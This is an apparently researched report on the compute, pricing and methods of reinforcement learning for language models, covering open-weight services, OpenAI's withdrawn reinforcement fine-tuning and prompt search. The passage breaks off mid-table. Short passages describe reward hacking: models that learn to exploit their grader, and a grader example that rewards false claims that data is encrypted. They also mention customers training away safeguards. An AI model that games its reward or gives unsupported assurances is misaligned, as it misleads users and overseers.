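Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it with LoRA and GRPO. Both methods save memory, but neither speeds up generation, and outputs have become much longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 20 times as many outputs as InstructGPT's, and each could be at least 16 times as long. Most of the time in a training run now goes into generating these outputs, called rollouts.

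### Waiting for the longest answer

In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) timed GRPO training on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For the smaller model on problems from AMC12, an American mathematics competition, rollouts took 645 seconds per training step, or 66% of the total. The other 330 seconds or so included scoring, the update and copying the new parameters to the machines that generate text. On other workloads, rollouts took 50% to 76% of the step time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a seven-billion-parameter model, and *SortedRL* (2026) gives a figure of about 70% when answers can reach 16,000 tokens.

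The highest share in Gholipour and colleagues' measurements came from a mix of tasks with a median answer of only 366 tokens, compared with 5,434 for AMC12. But one answer in a hundred in that mix was longer than about 6,300 tokens. An ordinary training step can't finish until its last answer does, so a few long answers can hold up thousands of short ones. In the *EfficientRollout* measurements, 99% of the answers were complete after 30 seconds, but the whole batch took about 88, so two-thirds of the generation time was spent waiting for the last 1%.

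Meanwhile, much of the hardware is idle. If $E$ machines each hold a copy of the model, machine $e$ works for $b_e$ seconds, and the whole phase lasts $T$ seconds, the idle share is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_e b_e}{E\,T}$$

If four machines work for 94, 70, 60 and 50 seconds, the phase lasts 94 seconds and the idle share is 1 − 274/376, or 27%. Gholipour and colleagues measured idle shares between 17% and 57%.

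Assigning answers to machines more cleverly made almost no difference when Gholipour and colleagues tried it. Their scheduler knew the exact length of every answer in advance, but its finishing time was within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's, because the tokens of the longest answer have to be generated one after another on any machine. The remaining options are to move other answers off that machine or to stop the long answer. Moving the others helps because an answer that shares a machine with 255 others is generated at half the speed of one that has it alone. TAILROLL does both, but it stops an answer only when enough of the others in its GRPO group are complete, and the update then ignores the unfinished text. This reduced the time per step by 21% to 22% on long reasoning tasks.

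The answers it cuts off are always long, so the policy might learn less from problems that need long reasoning. The reward was comparable over 300 steps, which is encouraging, but that is a short run compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

Tools add a second kind of delay. A coding agent may write some tokens, run a test suite and read the result dozens of times in one rollout. *Heddle* (2026) found that both the writing and the tool calls vary widely in length on a typical coding task, and that the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median.

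People also have to build the environments where agents practice, such as an imitation banking website, and GPU-hour totals don't include that work. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data and environments. The manager, who has a product to sell, says more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

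### Slightly outdated rollouts

Developers can also train asynchronously, with some accelerators generating answers continuously while others calculate updates. Updates then don't have to wait for generation, but the answers come from a policy that is a few updates old.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two ways to do this. In the first, the policy writes a large batch of answers, and the software splits it into $k$ parts and makes one update from each. By the last part, the policy has changed $k-1$ times since it wrote the answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek did something similar with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, splitting each batch of 8,192 outputs into 16 updates.

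The second way, PipelineRL, sends the new parameters to the generating machines after every update, even in the middle of an answer, so a long answer can contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Training pauses if it gets more than $k$ steps ahead of generation. Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight steps worked best. Both methods led to about the same final accuracy, but PipelineRL reached it with much less computation because fewer machines were idle.

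Asynchrony doesn't remove the idle time among the generating machines themselves. Gholipour and colleagues measured an idle share of 17% without asynchrony, 22% when rollouts could be one step old and 27% when they could be two steps old. The software starts more rollouts at once to keep the updates supplied, but the extra ones queue on machines that are already busy while others run out of work.

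Answers sampled from an older version of the model also need a correction. PPO's probability ratio $w_t$ was meant to provide it, but PPO's clipping can exclude rare tokens after very small absolute changes in their probability. If a token with a positive advantage rises in probability from 0.010 to 0.013, its ratio is 1.3, which is above the usual limit of 1.2, so it drops out of all later updates from that batch.

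The Chinese company MiniMax ran into this while it trained the model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) with 16 updates per batch. The tokens that dropped out included "Wait" and "However", with which a model begins to question its own reasoning. MiniMax's replacement, CISPO, keeps every token in the update and only limits how much weight the ratio can give it:

$$\min(w_t,\,c)\;A_t\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

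Here $c$ is the upper limit, and the software treats the weight as a constant when it takes the derivative. In MiniMax's own comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on competition problems in half as many steps.

The ratio can be wrong even for a fresh answer, because generation and training run on different software that rounds numbers differently. MiniMax found that this mismatch had kept the reward from rising. Both teams reduced the mismatch by calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers.

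### Three published bills

Developers seldom publish what their reward training cost. *DeepSeek-R1* and *MiniMax-M1* did so in 2025, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) published a table of GPU-hours in October 2026:

| Run | Accelerator-hours | Stated cost | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 (H800) | $294,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the example answers, the final model | Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, trials with a 30-billion-parameter model |
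| MiniMax-M1 | About 258,000 (H800) | $534,700 | The complete reinforcement learning run | Further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, supervised fine-tuning |
| Evon-RL-Gen | 763 (H200) | None | The released run of 40 steps | Tests, retries, discarded runs |

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per accelerator per hour. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 512 accelerators for about 198 hours and accounts for $202,000 of DeepSeek's total. MiniMax also used 512 accelerators, for three weeks, and its rental price works out to about $2.07 per accelerator per hour.

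These prices each cover one successful run by a company that already had a strong model. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. That implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or more than $5 million at DeepSeek's rate. MiniMax's figure also excludes the further pretraining and fine-tuning that the company considered necessary preparation for the reward training.

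The October 2026 run was small by comparison. It took 763 hours, or 1.4% of the roughly 53,000 hours in its table, most of which went to continued pretraining and example answers. At an assumed $3 per hour, the run would cost about $2,300. That low cost probably reflects its developers' choice to do little reward training more than a fall in prices since 2025.

Academic runs are in the same range. Training an eight-billion-parameter agent in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) took about 288 H200-hours, or three days on four accelerators, and every comparison took another run of about the same size. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) lists $76 and $108 for reinforcement learning on two agent benchmarks, excluding discarded runs. Many other projects report no figure, so *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* infers their hours from published training scripts.

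### What more computing buys

A developer with a budget also wants to know how much another thousand GPU-hours will improve the model. Khatri and colleagues ran more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments to study this. That would cost about $1 million at $2.49 per hour, the H100 rental price used in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, but they used GB200s, which are newer and presumably cost more.

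They trained mostly a model with eight billion parameters on math problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $R_C$ is the rate after $C$ hours of computing. $A$ is the ceiling the rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the hours of computing needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

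A hypothetical method starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 2,000 hours and $B$ at 2. It reaches 28% after 1,000 hours, 40% after 2,000, about 58% after 8,000 and 59% after 16,000, so the last 8,000 hours add less than two points. A second method has a ceiling of 50% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 1,000 hours. It is ahead after 1,000 hours, at 35%, but far behind after 8,000, at just under 50%. A developer who compared the two in a short test would choose the wrong one for a long run.

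The formula predicted long runs well. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, the extended curve stayed close to the measured results up to 100,000. The fit has to leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is irregular, so a small project may end before it could use the method.

Several choices raised the ceiling in the first round of tests, including replacing DAPO's clipped update with CISPO. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. The speed was mostly affected by other choices, including how the software averages over tokens, how it rescales the advantages, and whether it generates continuously or in batches.

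The distinction between the two groups was less clear in the second round. The team combined the best choices into a recipe named ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 hours. This time most versions, even the one that went back to DAPO's update, ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Several of the choices seem to protect against the same instabilities, so each one matters less when the others are in place. Repeated runs of the same recipe also differed by about two points in their ceilings.

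A larger model, longer answers and larger batches all raised the ceiling of the full recipe, but required more computing. Longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first. The larger model, a version of Llama 4, overtook the final result of the eight-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computing. So for a hard task, starting with a better model may take less computing than training a weak one for longer.

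### Ord's argument and a reply

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford thinks the returns from reinforcement learning are poor even when everything works. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show the score on AIME problems as computing grows by a factor of 100. When the model uses more computing to answer, by thinking for longer, the score rises from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI uses more computing for reinforcement learning, the score rises only from about 33% to 66%.

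The line for reward training is about half as steep as the line for thinking, and the scale is logarithmic, so reward training needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. By this estimate, 10,000 times more computing for reward training improves the score as much as 100 times more thinking. Ord checks this against later models. In a chart for o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as reward training grew by a factor of 10,000. On other tests, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, after roughly ten times the reward training.

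According to Ord, companies could accept such poor returns because they initially spent very little on reward training. If reward training costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by less than a tenth. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that spending on reward training for Grok 4 had reached the level of pretraining in July 2025. Ord links the poor returns to how little information a pass-or-fail reward provides per token, a point he makes in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He concedes there that some information is much more valuable to a user than other information.

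Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to a higher score, but doubts the factor of 10,000. It objects that Ord reads slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the computing axis. This is only partly fair, since Ord also cites a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though those tests used much less computing than o1 or o3. Thinking also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

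Under Khatri and colleagues' formula, the gain from ten times more computing depends on where a run is on its curve, so a single exchange rate between computing and performance looks doubtful. With $B$ at about 2, the value for ScaleRL in the 16,000-hour tests, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the computing. But that model's ceiling is near 61%, so no amount of further training would bring it to 80% correct.

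Ord's argument is about companies at the far end of that curve, while the router firm would be at the beginning, where the total cost is small.

### Training on Tinker

Until recently, the firm would still have needed a cluster. A model with a trillion parameters takes about 2 TB of memory just to run. In October 2025, Thinking Machines began to sell access to such hardware through a service named Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the division of labor. The customer writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer, and the service does the heavy calculations when the loop asks for them:

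1. The customer's program sends questions to a function named `sample` and gets answers back.
2. The program scores the answers with the customer's own reward function and works out the advantages.
3. It sends the answers and advantages to `forward_backward`, which calculates the gradients.
4. It calls `optim_step`, which updates the adapter, and starts again with new questions.

A fourth function, `save_state`, stores the adapter so that training can resume later. Tinker receives only the numbers that the reward function returns. Together AI offers a similar service for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, in which the customer also writes the training loop, according to *Together Post-Training*.

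Tinker offers some of the largest open-weight models. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers could fine-tune it on Tinker immediately. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so it uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for any one token. Tinker's prices depend mostly on the number of parameters in use, so a very large model of this kind can cost less than a small one that uses all its parameters.

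### The price of one job

Suppose the router firm has 2,000 customer questions and goes through them three times, with 16 rollouts per question each time, for a total of 96,000 rollouts. Each prompt contains the question and a page of the manual, 1,000 tokens in all. Each rollout averages 1,500 tokens, most of them reasoning before the short answer. The service processes 96 million prompt tokens, generates 144 million tokens and trains on all 240 million.

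Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a price per million tokens for each of these operations. In November 2026 the job would have cost:

| Model | Parameters (in use per token) | Reading | Generating | Training | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $211 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $533 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | $2.205 | $5.49 | $4.84 | $2,164 |
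| Inkling | 975 billion (41 billion) | $1.87 | $4.68 | $5.61 | $2,200 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $11,856 |

For Inkling, that is $180 for reading, $674 for generating and $1,346 for training. The rollouts make up only 39% of the bill, although they take most of the time in the measurements above. This is partly because the update processes the prompts as well as the answers. Tinker also charges by the token, so the firm doesn't pay directly for machines that sit idle during a slow answer, though Thinking Machines presumably includes some of that idle time in its prices.

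The length of the reasoning affects the total most. With 10,000 tokens per rollout instead of 1,500, the Inkling job would cost about $10,600. A KL penalty could add $1,346, because Tinker bills an extra pass through the model at the training price. Using a language model to judge correctness would also add to the cost. The 16 rollouts for a question share a prompt, and Tinker charges a fifth of the usual price for prompt tokens it still has in memory, which could save up to $135.

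Renting the hardware would make little sense for a job this size. Inkling's parameters alone would fill 25 accelerators with 80 GB each, and at $2.49 an hour each, $2,200 would rent them for about a day and a half. Renting may make sense for small models. Huynh (2026), whose company Beam rents out GPUs, estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time when customers could run the model themselves. Thinking Machines says it has passed on its efficiency gains in price cuts, but Huynh notes that the training price for Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 in July 2026.

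At Yao and colleagues' 2023 prices, reward training for OPT-175B cost about $38 per million tokens. The Inkling job costs about $9 per million, for a model with more than five times as many parameters. Much of the difference comes from LoRA and from using only 41 billion parameters per token, so the comparison doesn't show how much the price of computing fell. The firm still pays less, whatever the cause. Even ten attempts at getting the reward right would cost about $22,000, and anyone with a credit card and a program that scores answers can start.

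### A model that writes database queries

Thinking Machines reports that its customers have trained models for financial judgment, hardware design and search that beat the leading general models at those tasks. The best-documented commercial example comes from Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company that ran the training itself. Its model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R2, turns plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Reward training suits this task well because a program can run the query and compare the result with the correct one. A wrong query can return the correct rows by accident, so Snowflake added unusual rows to the test databases to catch such queries.

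Snowflake reports that the model scored 48.7 on the company's own benchmark, compared with 47.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.3 for Claude 4.7, and that it is at least 30 times smaller than other high-performing models. Because Snowflake designed the test and the lead over Gemini is under one point, it is safer to conclude that the model is about as good as the other two and much cheaper to run. A public version of the recipe, which is easier to check, applies GRPO to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and raised accuracy on a public benchmark from 59.9% to 70.4%.

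Snowflake also says its training software cut the training time for Arctic-Text2SQL-R2 from about five days to 36 hours on 32 H200s, partly by processing a prompt once for all the rollouts that share it. The 36-hour run took about 1,150 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $3,500 at $3 per GPU-hour. On the public recipe, the same software was only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as the alternatives.

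## 2024 to 2026: reward training offered on closed models, then withdrawn

The router firm can't run the training loop on a closed model, but the model's owner can run it for the firm. Scoring answers doesn't require access to the parameters, so the firm can supply the questions and the grader while the owner does everything else on its own machines. The firm then gets the name of a new model, which it can send requests to like any other.

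OpenAI announced a service of this kind, reinforcement fine-tuning, in December 2024 and first tried it with a limited group of customers. In May 2025 it opened the service to all verified organizations for its o4-mini model. According to *Fine-tuning updates*, the launch post on OpenAI's developer forum, this was the first time customers could fine-tune one of the company's reasoning models. One developer replied that handing over a government ID for verification was too risky.

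### What the customer supplied

A customer uploaded a set of questions, with any reference answers the grader needed, and a second set for validation. OpenAI's software then repeatedly sampled answers, scored them and updated the model. A grader could compare an answer with a reference, run a short Python program or use another model to score it, and a formula could combine several graders. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, and in its version of the service the formula can multiply scores and take a maximum. The router firm could therefore use its reward unchanged, with a model to check correctness and a few lines of code to count words.

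On Tinker, the customer computes the rewards and sends only the numbers, whereas OpenAI ran the grader on its own machines, so customers had to hand it over. When a developer asked in the launch thread about connecting scoring models that ran on another server, OpenAI replied that it did not yet support this, although VentureBeat reported at the launch that companies could use outside models as graders. In Microsoft's version, a Python grader gets one processor core, two minutes and no network access, which is plenty for counting words but prevents it from looking anything up online.

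### Half for the label, half for the explanation

The security example in OpenAI's guide shows how such a grader behaves. One question is whether a company encrypts data in transit. The company's policy covers the encryption of stored data but doesn't mention data in transit, so the correct label is "needs review". OpenAI's instructions to the grading model include four sample explanations with scores. If we add a plausible label to each, the rewards are:

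| Explanation, in short | Label | Label score | Explanation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data is encrypted, but transit needs a review | needs review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data is encrypted in transit and at rest | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All data is protected with encryption | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Data is not encrypted in transit | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward is about 0.34. If the update subtracts this average, as GRPO does, only the first answer has a positive advantage (about 0.66), and the other three become less likely.

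The result is worse when the model doesn't find the right answer. If it produces only the last three answers, the average falls to 0.125 and the second answer has an advantage of +0.125. Training then makes the model more likely to assure customers that their data is encrypted in transit, which the policy doesn't support. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this, since all three answers would earn zero and the group would have no effect. But the model would then learn nothing from partly correct explanations that come with a wrong label.

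### Price, limits and screening

OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, billed by the second, according to VentureBeat. The charge covered time spent generating and grading outputs, updating the model and validating it, but not time spent waiting in a queue or on steps lost to a failure. If an OpenAI model did the grading, its tokens cost extra. Customers who shared their datasets with OpenAI got a 50% discount.

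OpenAI's hourly price is hard to compare with Tinker's price per token, but OpenAI's guide includes the log of one step from a real job. The step used about 500 rollouts, averaging 3,376 tokens each, and took 732 seconds. Updating the model took 402 seconds, generating the rollouts took 227 and validation took 102, so generation was a smaller share of the time than in the open-weight runs. At $100 an hour, the step cost about $20, and the 20-step job would have cost around $400 if every step took as long.

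That works out to about $12 per million generated tokens. The router firm's job, with 144 million generated tokens, would have cost roughly $1,700 plus grading, compared with $2,200 with Inkling on Tinker. The estimate is rough because it assumes the job would run at the speed of a single logged step. Still, price was probably not the main obstacle to reward training on this closed model.

The amount of data wasn't much of an obstacle either. OpenAI allowed up to 50,000 training examples and 1,000 validation examples, and recommended starting with several dozen to a few hundred. It saved a copy of the model at each validation step and kept the three that scored best, so the customer could return to an earlier copy if the final one had learned to exploit the grader.

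Owners have a safety reason to limit this kind of access, because a customer who chooses the reward could train away the model's safeguards. OpenAI therefore screened the data automatically before training and tested the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category failed, OpenAI blocked the model and told the customer which category it had failed. The categories mostly covered harmful content and sensitive data, so the tests could miss a model that had learned to cheat its grader. For that reason, OpenAI also told customers to inspect the outputs themselves.

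### Results that OpenAI published

The evidence that the service worked comes mainly from OpenAI and its early customers. VentureBeat's article repeats these claims:

- Accordance AI improved accuracy on tax analysis by 39% (OpenAI's launch post rounds this to 40%).
- Ambience Healthcare's model for assigning medical billing codes scored 12 points above a baseline set by physicians.
- Harvey improved a score for extracting citations from legal documents by 20%.
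- Milo, which makes scheduling software, raised correctness on complicated cases by 25 points.
- SafetyKit raised its content moderation score from 86% to 90% in live use.

Only SafetyKit's result includes both a starting and a final score. Without both scores, a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 60% to 83%. OpenAI also had an incentive to choose its most successful customers, and the list doesn't show how much of each gain a better prompt would have achieved. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes tasks that suit the method, such as code that has to pass tests and labels that experts agree on, so the gains were plausibly real, but their size is much less certain.

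### The closure

On May 7, 2026, about a year after the launch, OpenAI notified developers that it was winding down fine-tuning of every kind. It set three dates:

- From May 7, organizations that had never used fine-tuning could no longer start.
- From July 2, organizations could not create new jobs if they hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- After January 6, 2027, nobody can create new jobs.

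By December 2026, weeks before the official closing date, there was almost certainly no model left that customers could train toward a reward on OpenAI's own platform. OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only model that supports reward training. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that on April 22, two weeks before the announcement, the company had already scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would add no new models to the platform during the closure.

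Customers who train on example answers also have little time left. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, one of the last models it lets them fine-tune, on January 14, 2027, and its fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. A version trained on the last permitted day will be usable for eight days. OpenAI gave notice on October 14, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, so either it counts GPT-4.1 as a specialized variant or it fell short of the policy.

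### Did better models make it unnecessary?

OpenAI explained the decision in an email that Sawers quotes. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer customers need fine-tuning.

This explanation fits some of what customers did with fine-tuning, such as keeping answers to a set length. But reward training was never used mainly for instructions and formats. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to use prompting or example answers for style and formatting, and to reserve reward training for tasks such as choosing the right tool or enforcing business rules. OpenAI's examples of tax analysis and medical coding are closer to those tasks.

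OpenAI's argument is stronger if it rests on the age of o4-mini, the only model that customers could train toward a reward. By May 2026 o4-mini was more than a year old, and many customers may have found that GPT-5.5 with no extra training did their task better than a trained o4-mini. That would explain falling demand, but the decline would then be partly a result of OpenAI's decision not to offer newer models for training. OpenAI has not published usage figures or a comparison of the two models, so outsiders can't check how much demand remained.

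In Sawers' article, Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, says that a few companies, such as Cursor and Cognition, do more reinforcement learning than ever, with their own specialists and hardware. Voss says everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around an unchanged model. If Voss is right, reward training is still worthwhile for companies with enough money and staff, and OpenAI's withdrawal of it mostly affects smaller customers who relied on someone else to run the training.

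Some of those customers objected on OpenAI's forum. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompting and document retrieval were not enough to keep a personality consistent, though this complaint concerns training on examples rather than rewards. Another, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money and said the change hurt the main appeal of its services. A contributor to *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power. None offered evidence about OpenAI's motives.

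### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft was expanding reward training on the same models while OpenAI was closing it down. Microsoft made o4-mini training generally available in September 2025 (Muralidharan, 2025, *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry*) and extended the service to 13 regions at lower rates in April 2026. In May, the month of OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft moved reward training for GPT-5 out of preview, but only for customers it approves. OpenAI's own guide never listed GPT-5 for this kind of training.

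Microsoft's schedule as of June 2026 gives existing customers much more time than OpenAI does:

| Model | Kind of training | Last new job at OpenAI | Last use at OpenAI | Training at Microsoft until at least | Last use at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Reward | October 23, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | April 16, 2027 | October 16, 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Reward | Not offered | Not offered | February 6, 2027 | Not listed |
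| GPT-4.1 | Examples | January 6, 2027 | January 14, 2027 | April 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 |

If Microsoft has kept to this schedule, a small group of customers can still train OpenAI's closed models toward their own rewards in December 2026. New customers lost access to o4-mini training when the base model retired in October, and GPT-5 training is open only by invitation. A firm without an existing account or an invitation therefore can't train these models through Microsoft either. For customers with access, Microsoft pauses a job when its bill reaches $5,000, but sets no further limit once the customer resumes it.

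Microsoft introduced a broader service in June 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in a private copy of a customer's working environment, where an agent can practice with simulated tools instead of the real systems. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* adds that Microsoft's own MAI models can learn from customers' workflows in this way. The service launched in private preview, and customers worked with Microsoft's engineers rather than starting jobs themselves.

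Microsoft reports that its human resources department used Frontier Tuning to raise the share of tasks completed successfully from 13% to 87%. The service also changes the agent's instructions, its tools and the software that coordinates them. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes, and Microsoft doesn't separate their effect from that of training the model.

### Other owners

Sawers wrote in May 2026 that business customers could still fine-tune closed models from Google and Anthropic, with Gemini available through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. "Fine-tuning" usually means training on example answers, and Sawers doesn't mention customers' rewards, so the article doesn't show that either company sold reward training. It also doesn't cover Amazon's and Mistral's own models. Before choosing any of these platforms, the router firm would need to ask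 which models it can train, whether it can supply a grader, and how long the trained model will remain available.

### When the base model retires

A fine-tuned closed model can be used only as long as its base is available. Training changes the parameters of one particular model, or adds a few that work only with that model, and the customer can't take either elsewhere. A developer in the forum thread about the closure asked whether the money spent on training would be wasted once OpenAI retired the base. For the trained model itself, it would be, unless the customer can arrange continued access. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to negotiate this with its sales team.

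Willison (2025) quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI in April 2025 as saying that the company wanted to give developers a stable experience and "not force them to swap models every few months". The o4-mini model lasted about 18 months, so OpenAI arguably kept to that. But a customer who finished training in April 2026, just before the shutdown notice, had only six months to recover the cost. Switching to a successor may take little more than testing and adjusting prompts for a customer who hasn't trained the model, but one who has needs a successor that can be trained too. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for fine-tuned o4-mini models, but that model was not on its list for reward training.

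Owners can also extend their deadlines. In February 2026, Microsoft guaranteed existing customers access to GPT-4o training only until the end of September, but by June it had moved the date to April 2027. These customers benefit from such extensions but can't plan on them.

A customer still has its questions and grader after a shutdown. If the router firm had trained o4-mini, it could take its 2,000 questions and grader to a service for open-weight models and train again for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. It would have to check the grader against the new model, which might exploit it in different ways. But it could then store the base model and its adapter, and keep using both for as long as it could find hardware to run them.

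## 2022 to 2026: learning from rewards when a model returns only text

The router firm can also use its questions and grader with a closed model that returns only text. It can use the reward to pick the best of several answers, improve the prompt, train a small model that gives advice, or steer an agent partway through a task. All of these methods work through an ordinary service, without the token probabilities that the adapters of 2023 needed.

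### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest method is best-of-$n$ sampling, which sends the customer the highest-scoring of $n$ answers to the same question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the grader recognizes a success, the customer gets a good answer with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1 and $n$ at 16, this is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. The firm pays for 16 answers to every question. Each additional answer adds less to the probability, which is 57% with 8 answers and 97% with 32.

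Reward training moves this cost to the start. Suppose an answer costs $0.01 and the training costs $10,000, after which a single answer from the trained model succeeds 81% of the time at the same price. The firm then saves 15 answers, or $0.15, on every query, so the training pays for itself after

$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{15 \times \$0.01} \approx 67{,}000 \text{ queries}$$

That takes two weeks at 5,000 queries a day and about 22 months at 100 a day, which is longer than OpenAI kept o4-mini available. If training costs $2,200, as the Inkling job on Tinker did, the firm breaks even after about 15,000 queries. If four answers per question are enough, the firm saves only $0.03 per query and needs 333,000 queries to recover $10,000.

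The formula also assumes that every question has the same 10% chance of success. If the model always gets one question in ten right and the other nine wrong, the average is still 10%, but drawing 16 answers doesn't raise it. Real tasks fall between these two cases, so the firm should measure the gain on its own questions.

The grader is a bigger problem. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, and the software picks at random among the accepted answers. About 31% of the accepted answers are then wrong, and the success rate at $n = 16$ falls from 81% to 63%. A flawed grader harms reward training too, but training uses only questions the firm has prepared, so the grader can compare each answer with one written by staff. Best-of-$n$ requires scoring answers to every live customer question, and new questions have no reference answers, so the firm would need a reliable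 way to check live answers against the manual.

### Searching for a better prompt

Using a better prompt takes much less computation because the model still writes only one answer. People usually improve prompts by hand, but a program can do it with a reward. *RLPrompt* (2022) trained a small policy network to choose the tokens of a prompt one by one. The large model then used the finished prompt on the task, and its score was the network's reward. Training changed only the small network, so the large model could be one like GPT-3, which outsiders used through a service.

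The score shows how well a prompt worked but gives no reason, even when the reason is available. A compiler, for example, prints an error message before the grader turns the failure into a zero. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave such messages to a language model and had it rewrite the prompt. Their software keeps a pool of prompts and repeats four steps:

1. It takes a prompt from the pool, runs it on three training questions, and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any written feedback.
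2. A language model reads the record and writes a revised prompt.
3. The software tests the revised prompt on the same three questions and discards it unless the score improves.
4. If the score does improve, the software tests the new prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, the software returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

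Step 1 sometimes starts from a prompt other than the best one so far. Suppose prompt A solves validation questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only question 4, and prompt C solves questions 1 and 2. The software drops C because A solves both of C's questions and one more. It then picks A three times out of four and B one time out of four, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the top score. B has the lowest average, but it may contain an idea that A lacks. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

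One test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once, summarizes what it finds and searches again. The original prompt for the second search was one sentence requesting a query. The final version fills most of a page and instructs the model to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first article gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the surrounding region, the model should search for the region. The instructions for rewriting also call for specialized facts about the task, so a prompt can contain information that the model never learned, such as details of a new router.

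Agrawal and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, where both are possible. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
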